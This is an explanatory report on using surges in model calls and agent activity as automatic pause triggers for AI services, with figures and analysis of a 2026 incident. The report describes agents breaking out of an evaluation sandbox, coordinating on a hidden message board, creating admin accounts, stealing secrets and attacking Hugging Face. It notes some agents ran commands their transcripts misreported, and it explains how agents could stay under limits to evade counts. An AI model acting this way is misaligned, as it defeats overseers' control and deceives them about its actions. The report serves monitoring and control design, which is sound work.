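# Surges in AI model calls and agent activity as triggers for an automatic pause

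## What a volume trigger is and why one has been proposed

A volume trigger is a rule that slows or halts AI services when a count of AI activity passes a set limit. Providers, the companies that run AI models, receive requests from people typing into a chat window and from agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. An agent can go wrong very quickly and in many copies at once. Proponents of volume triggers hope that such an event would show up as a jump in the counts before anybody understood what was happening.

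The idea comes from stock exchanges, which stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. Few people have developed it for AI. The most direct proposal dates from December 2025 and takes up less than a page of a longer paper.

### One task, four counts

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also gives a hypothetical example of the activity a volume trigger could count, in which a group of agents produces a financial analysis. Agent A splits up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

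Whenever one of these agents has to decide or write something, its software sends a request to an AI model and gets an answer. This exchange is a model call, and it usually goes through an API, the interface programs use to reach the model. Providers measure the length of a call in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. A tool invocation is a single use of something outside the model by an agent, such as B opening a web page, D running its code, or A sending C a message. An agent session is one continuous run of an agent, including all its model calls.

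The paper gives no counts for the task. The figures here are an illustration.

| | Agent sessions | Model calls | Tool invocations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (plans, delegates, writes up) | 1 | 6 | 3 | 40,000 |
| Agent B (searches) | 1 | 10 | 9 | 120,000 |
| Agent C (reads filings) | 1 | 12 | 6 | 200,000 |
| Agent D (runs code) | 1 | 8 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Whole task | 4 | 36 | 23 | 420,000 |

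One request from one person has led to 36 model calls. Some counts can also easily rise while others stay the same. Longer filings would increase Agent C's tokens but leave the number of sessions at four. If Agent D's code kept failing and the agent kept retrying, model calls and tool invocations would rise, again without a new session. Saying that activity rose tenfold therefore means little unless you also say which count rose.

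Engineers already limit these counts for individual agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computing clusters, gives each agent and each session a budget for tool calls, tokens and spending. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of autonomous agents, allows an agent 40 tool invocations per task, and 120 messages at each node of a task to prevent loops. Human adjudicators set both numbers. Agent B, with nine invocations, would stay far below the 40-invocation cap. In another illustration, 5,000 agents making 39 invocations each would all stay under it but would together make 195,000, and a volume trigger works on that total.

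### Measurement, limit, action

Any automatic halt needs something to measure, a limit, and an action to take when the measurement passes the limit. For a volume trigger, the measurement might be the number of agent sessions that customers started in the past five minutes. The limit might be a multiple of the baseline, which is the activity normally expected at that hour. The action could range from alerting the provider's staff to refusing all new model calls.

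A volume trigger can cause a false halt, pausing the service when there is no emergency and cutting off every customer whose work depends on it. It can also miss an emergency by failing to pause the service during one. Raising the limit makes false halts rarer but missed emergencies more common. To reduce both, a designer has to find a measurement that tracks emergencies more closely, so the choice of what to count matters at least as much as the limit.

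### The market model

US exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 22 percent in a day. When prices fall very fast, buyers step back because they cannot tell what is happening, which makes prices fall further. A pause gives buyers time to assess the situation and return.

The episode with the most bearing on AI is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which played out among trading programs within minutes. Share prices were already down that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). High-frequency traders, firms whose programs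 buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and later began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings, while standing orders to buy fell from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The contract had lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4 percent in the next 23. The shock had meanwhile spread to ordinary shares, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

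CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses like it. They are probably right, though we can't tell from one event what would have happened in the next five seconds without the pause.

The rule behind the pause reacted to price. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second just before the pause. The halts that cover the whole stock market did not trip. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the lowest threshold for those halts at the time was a 10 percent fall in the Dow. IT Brew reports that the Dow fell about 9 percent that afternoon.

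Today's limits are tighter. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, lists three, all measured against the previous day's close of the S&P 500. A fall of 7 percent or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading across the market for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. Trading in a single share also pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the preceding five minutes and does not move back within 15 seconds. Market-wide halts were triggered four times in March 2020, during the Covid-19 selloffs.

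All of these rules are triggered by price. For shareholders, a falling price is the harm, or very near it, whereas a count of model calls is only a proxy for harm. During the flash crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a volume count would certainly have registered something. But the fund's program was itself following a volume count, in effect treating heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, and the regulators concluded that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of this in volatile times. A jump in model calls is at least as ambiguous. It could come from an attack or a popular new product, and some harms need very few calls.

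Other fields without a price have the same problem. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton ask whether circuit breakers could keep military AI systems from escalating a conflict. Such circuit breakers would first need an "escalation metric" built from measures such as the growth in the number of combatants. Brown, Gould and Hamilton add that a stock exchange can stop trading because it has central control, which a battlefield lacks.

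Lawmakers have tried to tie AI shutdowns directly to harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system. Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci* lists scenarios for such an order, including an incident with at least ten victims, economic damage above $100 million, and an attempt by the system to hide or disable its off-switch. In the first two, the damage comes before the order. A count of model calls or agent activity might rise before the damage occurs, which is the main reason to accept it as a proxy for harm.

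### The proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that trade skills with one another. Tests of each agent alone could then miss it. They propose having agents deal with each other inside a controlled market governed by many safeguards, including circuit breakers.

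The breakers would slow or halt agents once monitoring found a breach of set thresholds. The paper suggests three things to monitor:

- rapid increases in the frequency of transactions between agents
- abnormal monopolisation of resources by a single group of agents
- the rate at which agents in the network create new tools

Only transaction frequency is a simple count of volume. Monopolisation is a share of a total, so it can rise while overall activity stays flat. Tool creation is also a count, but of one kind of output, and a burst of it could easily go unnoticed in the total number of model calls. For the related danger of runaway growth in capability, the paper adds a trigger based on how fast an existing agent generates new agents, with quarantine and strict resource quotas as the response.

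The response is tiered. At the lower end, the market would automatically raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. At the upper end, all non-essential agent activity across the system would pause. Any halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation could resume only once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. Most stock exchange halts end after a fixed time, so a false one lasts 15 minutes, whereas a false halt under this proposal would last as long as the investigation.

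The paper proposes no numerical thresholds, does not say which activity is essential, and reports no trial. It also assumes that every agent has a registered identity traceable to a legal owner and that the operator controls every channel in and out. Ordinary API traffic, spread over many providers, meets neither condition. The paper does anticipate that advanced agents would probably learn to keep their bursts just below any fixed limit, so it calls for conditions for a halt that change over time and stay hidden from the agents.

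A second proposal, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), also recommends tiered circuit breakers modelled on those in stock markets, but these would respond more to correlated behaviour, such as many agents switching between marketplaces, than to volume. It pairs them with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting action, to give others time to respond. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that writing on the governance of agents has not treated the stop itself, including its triggers and who has authority over it, as something to design.

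### Speed, and the case for counting

The case for making the first step automatic is that people are too slow. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to interact far too often for human overseers to follow, and they warn that a capable system might deliberately swamp human reviewers with requests. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company from public documents and questioned whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring was adequate given how fast agents act. For example, 1,000 agents that each make one tool call every ten seconds would make 180,000 calls in that half hour, and even a sound order to stop could come too late to be useful.

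Some institutions with direct responsibility seem to be moving toward a similar view. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, doubts that a human could realistically stay in the loop for every action an agent takes. OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, has acknowledged a need for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures", according to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*.

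The need for speed is a reason to make a halt automatic, but not by itself a reason to base it on counts. A content monitor, which reads prompts, outputs, actions or the model's written reasoning, can also trigger a halt without human help, and it has far more information to use. The case for counts is mostly practical. Providers already collect them for billing. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes quotas that track tokens, running time and API calls, and slow or cut off an agent that exceeds them. A quota can only stop an agent mid-run if its count is current, so providers probably have figures that are only a few seconds old, even if they bill monthly. Adding up those figures across all customers may take longer. Counting also doesn't require anyone to read what customers wrote, and it works the same way in any language and for kinds of attack that no one has seen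 before.

A volume trigger faces three difficulties. The most obvious is that activity can surge for harmless reasons. Tomašev and colleagues describe a possible "hyper-adoption" scenario, in which agents become so easy to deploy that the agent economy rapidly grows more complex, and this might well trip their own transaction counter. The second difficulty is privacy. A count leaves out the content of a customer's work but still records how much the customer is doing and when, and a trigger that can identify the source of a surge needs these records for every customer. The third is that no provider can see the calls that go to its competitors. A group of agents that spreads its work over five companies could look unremarkable to each of them, and AI services have no central exchange through which all traffic must pass.

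## Which emergencies would raise which counts, and by how much

An emergency can trip a volume trigger only if it raises a count that somebody is monitoring, and it can be obvious in one count but not show up in others. A model provider can count calls at its gateway, where it also checks which account is paying. A cloud host, the company that rents out the servers, can see how many machines a customer has started and how busy they are. A tool server, such as a search service or a store of software packages, records the tool calls it receives. Equipment at the network edge, where an organisation's systems connect to the internet, logs how much data leaves and where it goes.

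The table covers six emergencies. Its timings are rough estimates, since nobody has measured them.

| Emergency | Count likely to move first | Where to read it | How soon | Does the harm grow with volume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself through paid or stolen API access | Spending and concurrent sessions on the accounts it uses | Provider gateway | Hours | Yes |
| Many agents coordinate without permission | Messages between agents | Tool server | Hours, if anyone counts messages | Partly |
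| A cyberattack runs through a provider's models | Tool invocations of certain types, outbound connections | Tool server, network edge | Minutes, or never | Weakly |
| Many accounts misuse a model at once | New accounts, then model calls | Provider gateway | Hours to days | Usually |
| A rogue agent works inside a developer's research systems | Outbound data, sessions that no employee started | Network edge, cloud host | Unpredictable | Hardly |
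| A model runs on hardware outside any provider | Processor use, network traffic | Cloud host, network edge | Unpredictable | Yes, but no gateway records it |

### An agent that copies itself

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe three ways a group of agents with goals their developers never intended could add members. The group could steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, and use them to run more agents. It could break into other people's computers and install an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Or it could copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to servers outside its developer's control. Only running agents on API keys, whether stolen or paid for, would produce calls at a provider's gateway.

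Their growth model compares additions with losses. Suppose that each of N agents spends an average time τ on an attempt to add members, that a fraction q of attempts succeed, that a success adds κ agents on average, and that a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out in the same time. Then

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

and the group grows exponentially whenever κq is larger than μ. As an illustration, let an attempt take one hour, let one attempt in three succeed and add one agent, and let a tenth of the agents drop out every hour. The group then doubles about every three hours. If the provider cancelled stolen keys fast enough to remove more than a third of the agents every hour, the group would shrink.

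The danger is greater if the agents work together, because their chance of success then depends on how many of them there are. Crawley and Tanaka show that this can create a critical size. A group below it dies out, while a group above it grows rapidly, even if no single agent has become more capable. So a provider that watches a small group die out learns little about what a larger one would do. Ideally the limit would be below the critical size, but nobody knows what it is, and Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy model that makes no precise predictions.

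The best evidence on speed comes from copying onto hacked machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model given a single prompt broke into a server and installed a working copy of itself, which then attacked the next server, and so on. Making three copies on three continents took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy had kept copying at that pace, the population would have doubled every 54 minutes. A simulator from the same researchers produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to Live in the Future, which is nearly the same rate. The researchers call this an upper bound, and the test conditions made copying easier, since each server had one easy flaw and no defences, and the prompt told the model to replicate. An agent using stolen keys might multiply faster because it would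 have no large files to move, but only until the keys ran out.

Spending on the affected accounts would probably reveal this kind of growth before any total did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which nine agents worked a combined 800 hours for roughly $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, a group that starts with one agent and doubles every hour would spend about $8,300 in its first eight hours. Most customers would notice that on their bill, although some users spend similar amounts legitimately. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use uses more than $7,000 of tokens a day. The growth would also be harder to notice if the $8,300 were spread over 200 stolen keys, at about $40 each.

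### Coordination without permission

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation set up an unauthorised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI had launched all of these agents itself, so their coordination did not increase the number of sessions.

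The messages averaged about 560 an hour, which is tiny compared with any total of agent activity. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic's internal agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 1.3 million an hour. But OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, so the expected number of messages between them was zero. A counter for those messages alone could have tripped on the first evening, since more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

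Someone would have needed to know where to put that counter, because the agents wrote their messages by creating folders in the cache of a package store, which engineers would not normally think of as a messaging service. Counting messages also gets harder when agents belong to different owners. *AgentCity* defines how far a person can inspect a network as the share of its links they can see, and points out that one organisation cannot observe the links inside another. A message counter therefore works best within a single company.

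The size of a group of agents is very weak evidence of whether it is authorised. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved problem about the equations of fluid flow. That job was authorised, and it involved eight times as many agents as the message board.

### Cyberattacks and mass misuse

The damage from a cyberattack depends far more on the target than on the number of model calls. One session that reaches a hospital's records does more harm than 10,000 that fail. An attacker has to scan, log in and move files, but counting tool calls by type often won't reveal these steps because the types are too broad. When Air and colleagues tested closed models such as Claude and GPT, they gave each agent a single tool, a command line. A count by type would have put listing a folder and breaking into a server in the same category.

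The baseline for such tools is also high. Software engineering makes up nearly 50 percent of agent tool calls on Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and programmers' agents use the command line constantly. A provider could split the count by reading each command, but that would be content monitoring. It would be better to count connections to unfamiliar outside machines. Whoever runs the agent's computer can do this at the network edge, but a provider that only answers model calls usually can't, because the customer's own machine makes the connections.

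Mass misuse suits a volume trigger better. Each call in a wave of fraud or spam does a little harm, so the total harm is roughly proportional to the number of calls. Suppose 20,000 accounts each make 50 calls a day to write scam messages. That is a million calls, or 0.1 percent of a provider's traffic if it answers a billion a day. But if the provider normally gains 100,000 accounts a day and all 20,000 open on the same day, sign-ups rise by 20 percent, a much larger increase that also shows up earlier. If the operators used existing accounts, sign-ups would not rise, and the provider would have to look for many accounts behaving alike.

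### Inside a developer's own systems

A developer runs its most capable models on its own research systems, where baseline activity is high and rising. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June 2026, it got less work from agents than from humans.

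One more agent would raise the count at Anthropic by 0.003 percent. Its cost would be just as hard to spot. An agent running nonstop at $22.50 an hour costs $540 a day, while the median OpenAI researcher's usage costs more than $600 a day. The figures come from different companies and different months, but they suggest that a rogue agent could cost no more than one person's ordinary usage.

Whether an agent needs a lot of calls or computing power depends on its goal. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives one motive for taking extra computing power without permission: developers reward agents for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find. Such an agent would raise processor use, which a cloud host could see. An agent that quietly sabotages a safety experiment needs only a few calls. Copying out a stolen model with 122 billion parameters would cause a large spike in outbound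 data, about 122 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while the number of model calls stayed flat.

Counts read from an agent's own records may also be wrong. METR found that some of the OpenAI agents had worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another. About 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained such substitutions, all small in scale. It is safer to count tool calls at the tool server or the network edge, where the actions arrive.

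### Outside any provider

A gateway can't count calls to a model that runs on somebody else's hardware. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy carried its own weights and ran on the captured machine without outside help. Even a closed model can start a chain of such copies. Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy its own weights, but in 29 of 36 runs it broke into the target and installed a working open-weight model there. Anthropic's gateway would have recorded one session, and the installed model could have kept running after that session ended.

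A few traces remain elsewhere. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which hosts model files, so the download would have appeared in Hugging Face's logs among those of ordinary users. A cloud host might notice that a customer's idle processors had become busy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes ways to monitor the hardware instead, such as tracking chip shipments and classifying a data centre's activity from external measurements. It finds no technological hurdle to monitoring data centres, but rates the readiness of monitoring for consumer computers as low. The model that spread across three continents needed only one data-centre processor per copy, so a scheme that watched only large clusters could easily miss it.

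### The size problem

An extra 1,200 rogue sessions would add 4 percent to the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform. On a public service with 5 million sessions running at once (an illustrative figure), they would add 0.024 percent, which is too small an increase for any plausible limit on the total to catch.

A growing population eventually becomes visible against any baseline. The table assumes that the population starts from one copy and doubles every hour, with nothing stopping it.

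| Rise in concurrent sessions | Baseline of 30,000 | Baseline of 5 million (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 copies after 8.2 hours | 50,000 copies after 15.6 hours |
| 10 percent | 3,000 copies after 11.6 hours | 500,000 copies after 18.9 hours |
| 100 percent | 30,000 copies after 14.9 hours | 5 million copies after 22.3 hours |

The population doubles every hour, so it takes 15.6 hours, the base-2 logarithm of 50,000, to grow from one copy to 50,000. A baseline 167 times as large delays the signal by only 7.4 hours. At 15.6 hours, however, there are already 50,000 copies to shut down, and at the price used earlier they would have cost about $1.6 million. At the 54-minute doubling time in the experiment by Air and colleagues, the population would reach 50,000 in 14 hours.

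Spending on that scale doesn't prove much by itself. METR used about $400,000 of API credits over six days to investigate the July incident, mostly by having AI agents read transcripts.

A provider already working at full capacity cannot answer many more calls, so a surge would show up as queues and refusals. A trigger that counted only answered calls would miss much of it. Emberson and Sevilla found, in a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

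### Smaller baselines and ratios

Calls and tokens are the easiest counts for providers to get, but probably the least useful as triggers for a pause. Both have a vast baseline, and tokens also rise with the length of customers' documents. Concurrent sessions are closer to the number of active agents, but that number depends on what counts as one agent. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controlling agent and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system, while a gateway might record them as a dozen sessions. Tool invocations are more closely tied to harm because agents act on the world through them. Messages between isolated agents, new accounts and outbound data from a protected system are better still, because their baselines are small enough for a modest emergency to be noticeable.

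A content monitor can provide another count with a small baseline. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents attempt and blocks about one in 47,000, or roughly 690 a day. If the monitor blocked another 1,200 actions in a day, one from each of 1,200 agents, that day's total would be nearly three times the usual. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also reports that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people. A sudden rise in either figure might justify an alert even before anyone had read the transcripts.

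Ratios help because they cancel out ordinary growth. When a provider gains customers, sessions and tool invocations rise together, and invocations per session stay about the same. An agent trying to break into computer systems is likely to make far more invocations per session than a typical agent.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 0.1 percent of the 5 million sessions (5,000) normally make more than 300 tool invocations. Adding 1,200 rogue sessions that all pass 300 would raise total sessions by 0.024 percent, but the number of these heavy sessions by 24 percent. Adding 50,000 would raise the total by 1 percent and the share of heavy sessions from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The average number of invocations per session would move much less, because millions of normal sessions dilute it, so a designer should watch the share of unusual sessions instead.

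An agent copying itself would also raise the share of sessions running all night, because it would keep working during the hours when people are asleep and have mostly stopped giving instructions. Customers of a worldwide service live in different time zones, so the provider would have to measure this share separately for each customer. Many legitimate users now leave agents working overnight too.

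A change in the mix of work can leave the total almost unchanged. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the processing power allocated to training experiments on them fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss, so the total hardly changed. Separate baselines for different kinds of work would help detect such shifts. Anthropic sorts sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, into nine kinds, including fixing something broken and orchestrating other agents, and these very likely differ in how many tools they use.

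Recording all this detail costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that logging every model call and tool invocation becomes impractical for a large business, and they point to network engineers who log one packet in every 1,000. Such sampling is much better for estimating totals than for counting rare groups. Logging one session in 1,000 would give a good estimate of the 5 million total but would capture only about one of the 1,200 rogue sessions.

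### Counts that change their meaning

A limit that fits this year's models may be too high for next year's, because a better model needs fewer attempts to do the same damage. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the break-in and installation in 2 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 29 of 36. The expected number of runs per success fell from 18 to about 1.2. A trigger set at 18 attempts would probably have missed the newer model, and would have needed a limit about 14 times lower to catch it.

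Longer sessions raise the number running at once, even if the rate of new sessions stays the same. The number running equals the rate at which sessions start multiplied by how long they last. If customers start 60,000 sessions an hour (an illustration), 25,000 are running at any moment when each lasts 25 minutes, and 45,000 when each lasts 45 minutes, with no new customers or tasks. These durations are realistic for heavy use. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest-running Claude Code sessions went from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 within three months. A count of session starts alone would not have shown this change, so a designer should count both starts and running sessions.

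Ratios also drift. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, grew from 27 to 65 percent of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. A trigger set to fire when that share doubled would have fired during those 15 months simply because people were giving agents more to do.

### Loud, quiet and silent emergencies

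Fast copying through API access would noticeably raise call counts, though on a large public service the rise may take most of a day to show in the total. Mass misuse would also raise counts noticeably if it depends on new accounts or very many calls. Unauthorised coordination would barely change any total and would show clearly only in a count of messages between agents, which a designer would have to add specifically. Cyberattacks usually change the counts little, and so does a rogue agent inside a developer's systems unless it moves a lot of data or uses a lot of computing power. A model running on outside hardware does not affect API counts.

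Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a distinction that helps explain this pattern. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when many agents compete for resources faster than people can follow, because disconnecting the agents from each other stops the problem. For an AI system that deliberately works against its overseers, he recommends planned escalation, because such a system adapts to each response and might leave dormant copies, which make no calls, on scattered devices.

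A volume trigger is also more likely to catch accidents than deliberate evasion. Agents in a runaway loop don't try to stay under a limit, but an agent that does try may only need to copy itself more slowly. At one doubling a day, the population in the table would take more than two weeks to add 1 percent to the public service's traffic, and a growing provider's ordinary traffic could easily rise by more than 1 percent in that time.

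## What the counts showed in real incidents, 2025 and 2026

In early July 2026, heavy agent activity knocked out a server inside OpenAI, and the company paused some of its tests to investigate. Staff found a security breach, fixed it and restarted the tests. Four days later, agents in those tests still broke into Hugging Face. Of the incidents that companies and governments have described in any detail, this seems to be the only one in which heavy activity alerted anyone to a problem.

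### Three alarms at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

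| Date | Alarm | What staff concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which respond | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network | Let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed under sustained heavy agent activity | An unauthorised user had administrator-level control of the server | Rebuilt the server, removed a shared password, resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
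| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual API calls to do with accounts and permissions | Agents in an ExploitGym run were misbehaving and, a day later, had probably attacked Hugging Face | Stopped the runs |

OpenAI's report gives two slightly different accounts of how the activity was detected on 5 July. According to the main text, a monitoring alert flagged it, while according to the list of events, responders noticed it as they recovered from the outage. In both accounts, the limit that mattered was the server's capacity, which agents reached after holding administrator access for eight days. A volume trigger with a lower limit would have fired sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast activity grew during those eight days, which the report does not quantify.

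The main problem was probably an incomplete diagnosis rather than speed. The outage led to a pause of about two days, which OpenAI's staff used to look for a cause. They found a hole that explained what they had seen, closed it and told the company that makes the server software. On 7 July they could reasonably have believed that they had met the condition Tomašev and colleagues set for resuming after a halt. But they had missed that agents meant to work alone were cooperating, and that new agents might do the same on a new server. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

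An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had found one too. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what it meant. Any trigger should therefore show the people it alerts every earlier alarm from the same workload. Two alarms in eight days, both involving ExploitGym agents and the same server, were a much stronger reason to keep the test stopped than either alone.

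The alarm of 19 July is better evidence for an automatic halt. It went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. Halting the right runs at 12:03 would probably have prevented both, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, where the attack had ended six days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data.

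### Hourly rates

The message board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack, but these totals reveal little about what a counter would have recorded each hour. METR found that, excluding files, agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours after the opening message and 765 in the next three. Agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to send them, and the server stored each piece as a separate entry. With those included, the board gained about 1.1 million entries by the end of 13 July. The part of the server's storage that held the board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

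Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reports "tens of thousands of automated actions" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but a log of just over 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is closer to the smaller number, with about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover. These actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or nearly 108 hours, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The true total may be higher, since some actions may have left no trace.

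| What is counted | Period | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the board, without files | First 3 hours | 1,188 | 396 |
| Messages on the board, without files | Next 3 hours | 765 | 255 |
| Entries on the board, with pieces of files | 8–13 July | 1.1 million | 9,200 |
| All entries in that part of the server | 6–19 July | 20 million | 60,000 |
| Attacker actions recovered by Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 17,600 | 163 |
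| Attacker actions on the busiest day | 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |

The largest rate is nearly 370 times the smallest, although they all describe the same incident. The attack itself is the hardest part to see in the counts, because an agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 360 an hour, more than the hourly average of recovered actions on the busiest day.

The count of 20 million entries is a more promising trigger. METR judged from a first inspection that less than 5 percent of the entries that weren't messages came from ordinary use of the package server. If that is right, improper use outnumbered ordinary use by more than 19 to 1, and a plain count of new entries might have triggered a pause within hours. But METR's estimate is rough, and without figures for a normal fortnight we can't be sure what the baseline was. OpenAI had also just launched tens of thousands of agents,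 so staff would have had an innocent explanation for a jump in the count.

A count of sessions would not have helped. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (an illustrative figure at the low end of "tens of thousands"), 6 percent of them were on the message board and 3.5 percent joined the attack. More agents joined the board on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched new batches on those days, so staff knew why the number of sessions rose.

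The best candidate for a trigger is a much smaller count, the number of new administrator accounts on the package server. Agents created two on the evening of 26 June, nine minutes apart, the day before the port sweep raised an alarm and two weeks before the attack. New administrator accounts on such a server should be rare, and somebody should be able to explain each one, so a limit of one would have been reasonable. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

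### Activity before and after the break-in

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives the number of recovered actions for each day, and these figures do not clearly show an attack building up.

| | 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

Activity fell by 70 percent on 10 July, the day before the break-in. Agents spent that day on reconnaissance, which takes few actions, and one of them found working Hugging Face passwords exposed online. A trigger that compared each day with the one before would not have fired on 10 July but would have fired on 11 July, when the break-in was already under way.

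An accident on 12 July suggests that a partial halt would not have been enough to stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process killed them. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Recovered actions fell by about half, but the remaining agents still had the stolen passwords, and they copied Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July. The attack ended when Hugging Face cut off their access later that day.

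Hugging Face might have found a useful count in the requests on its own systems. The agents left a small program on some of its workers, the machines that process uploaded datasets. Each copy checked a dataset for new instructions every five seconds, or 720 times an hour. The agents ran code on 41 workers, so if all of them had run the program at once, a single dataset would have received about 29,500 requests an hour at a regular pace. Hugging Face instead found the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security records linked several suspicious signals.

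### OpenAI's claim for its content monitor

OpenAI has since extended a content monitor that reads its models' written reasoning. The company claims that this monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July.

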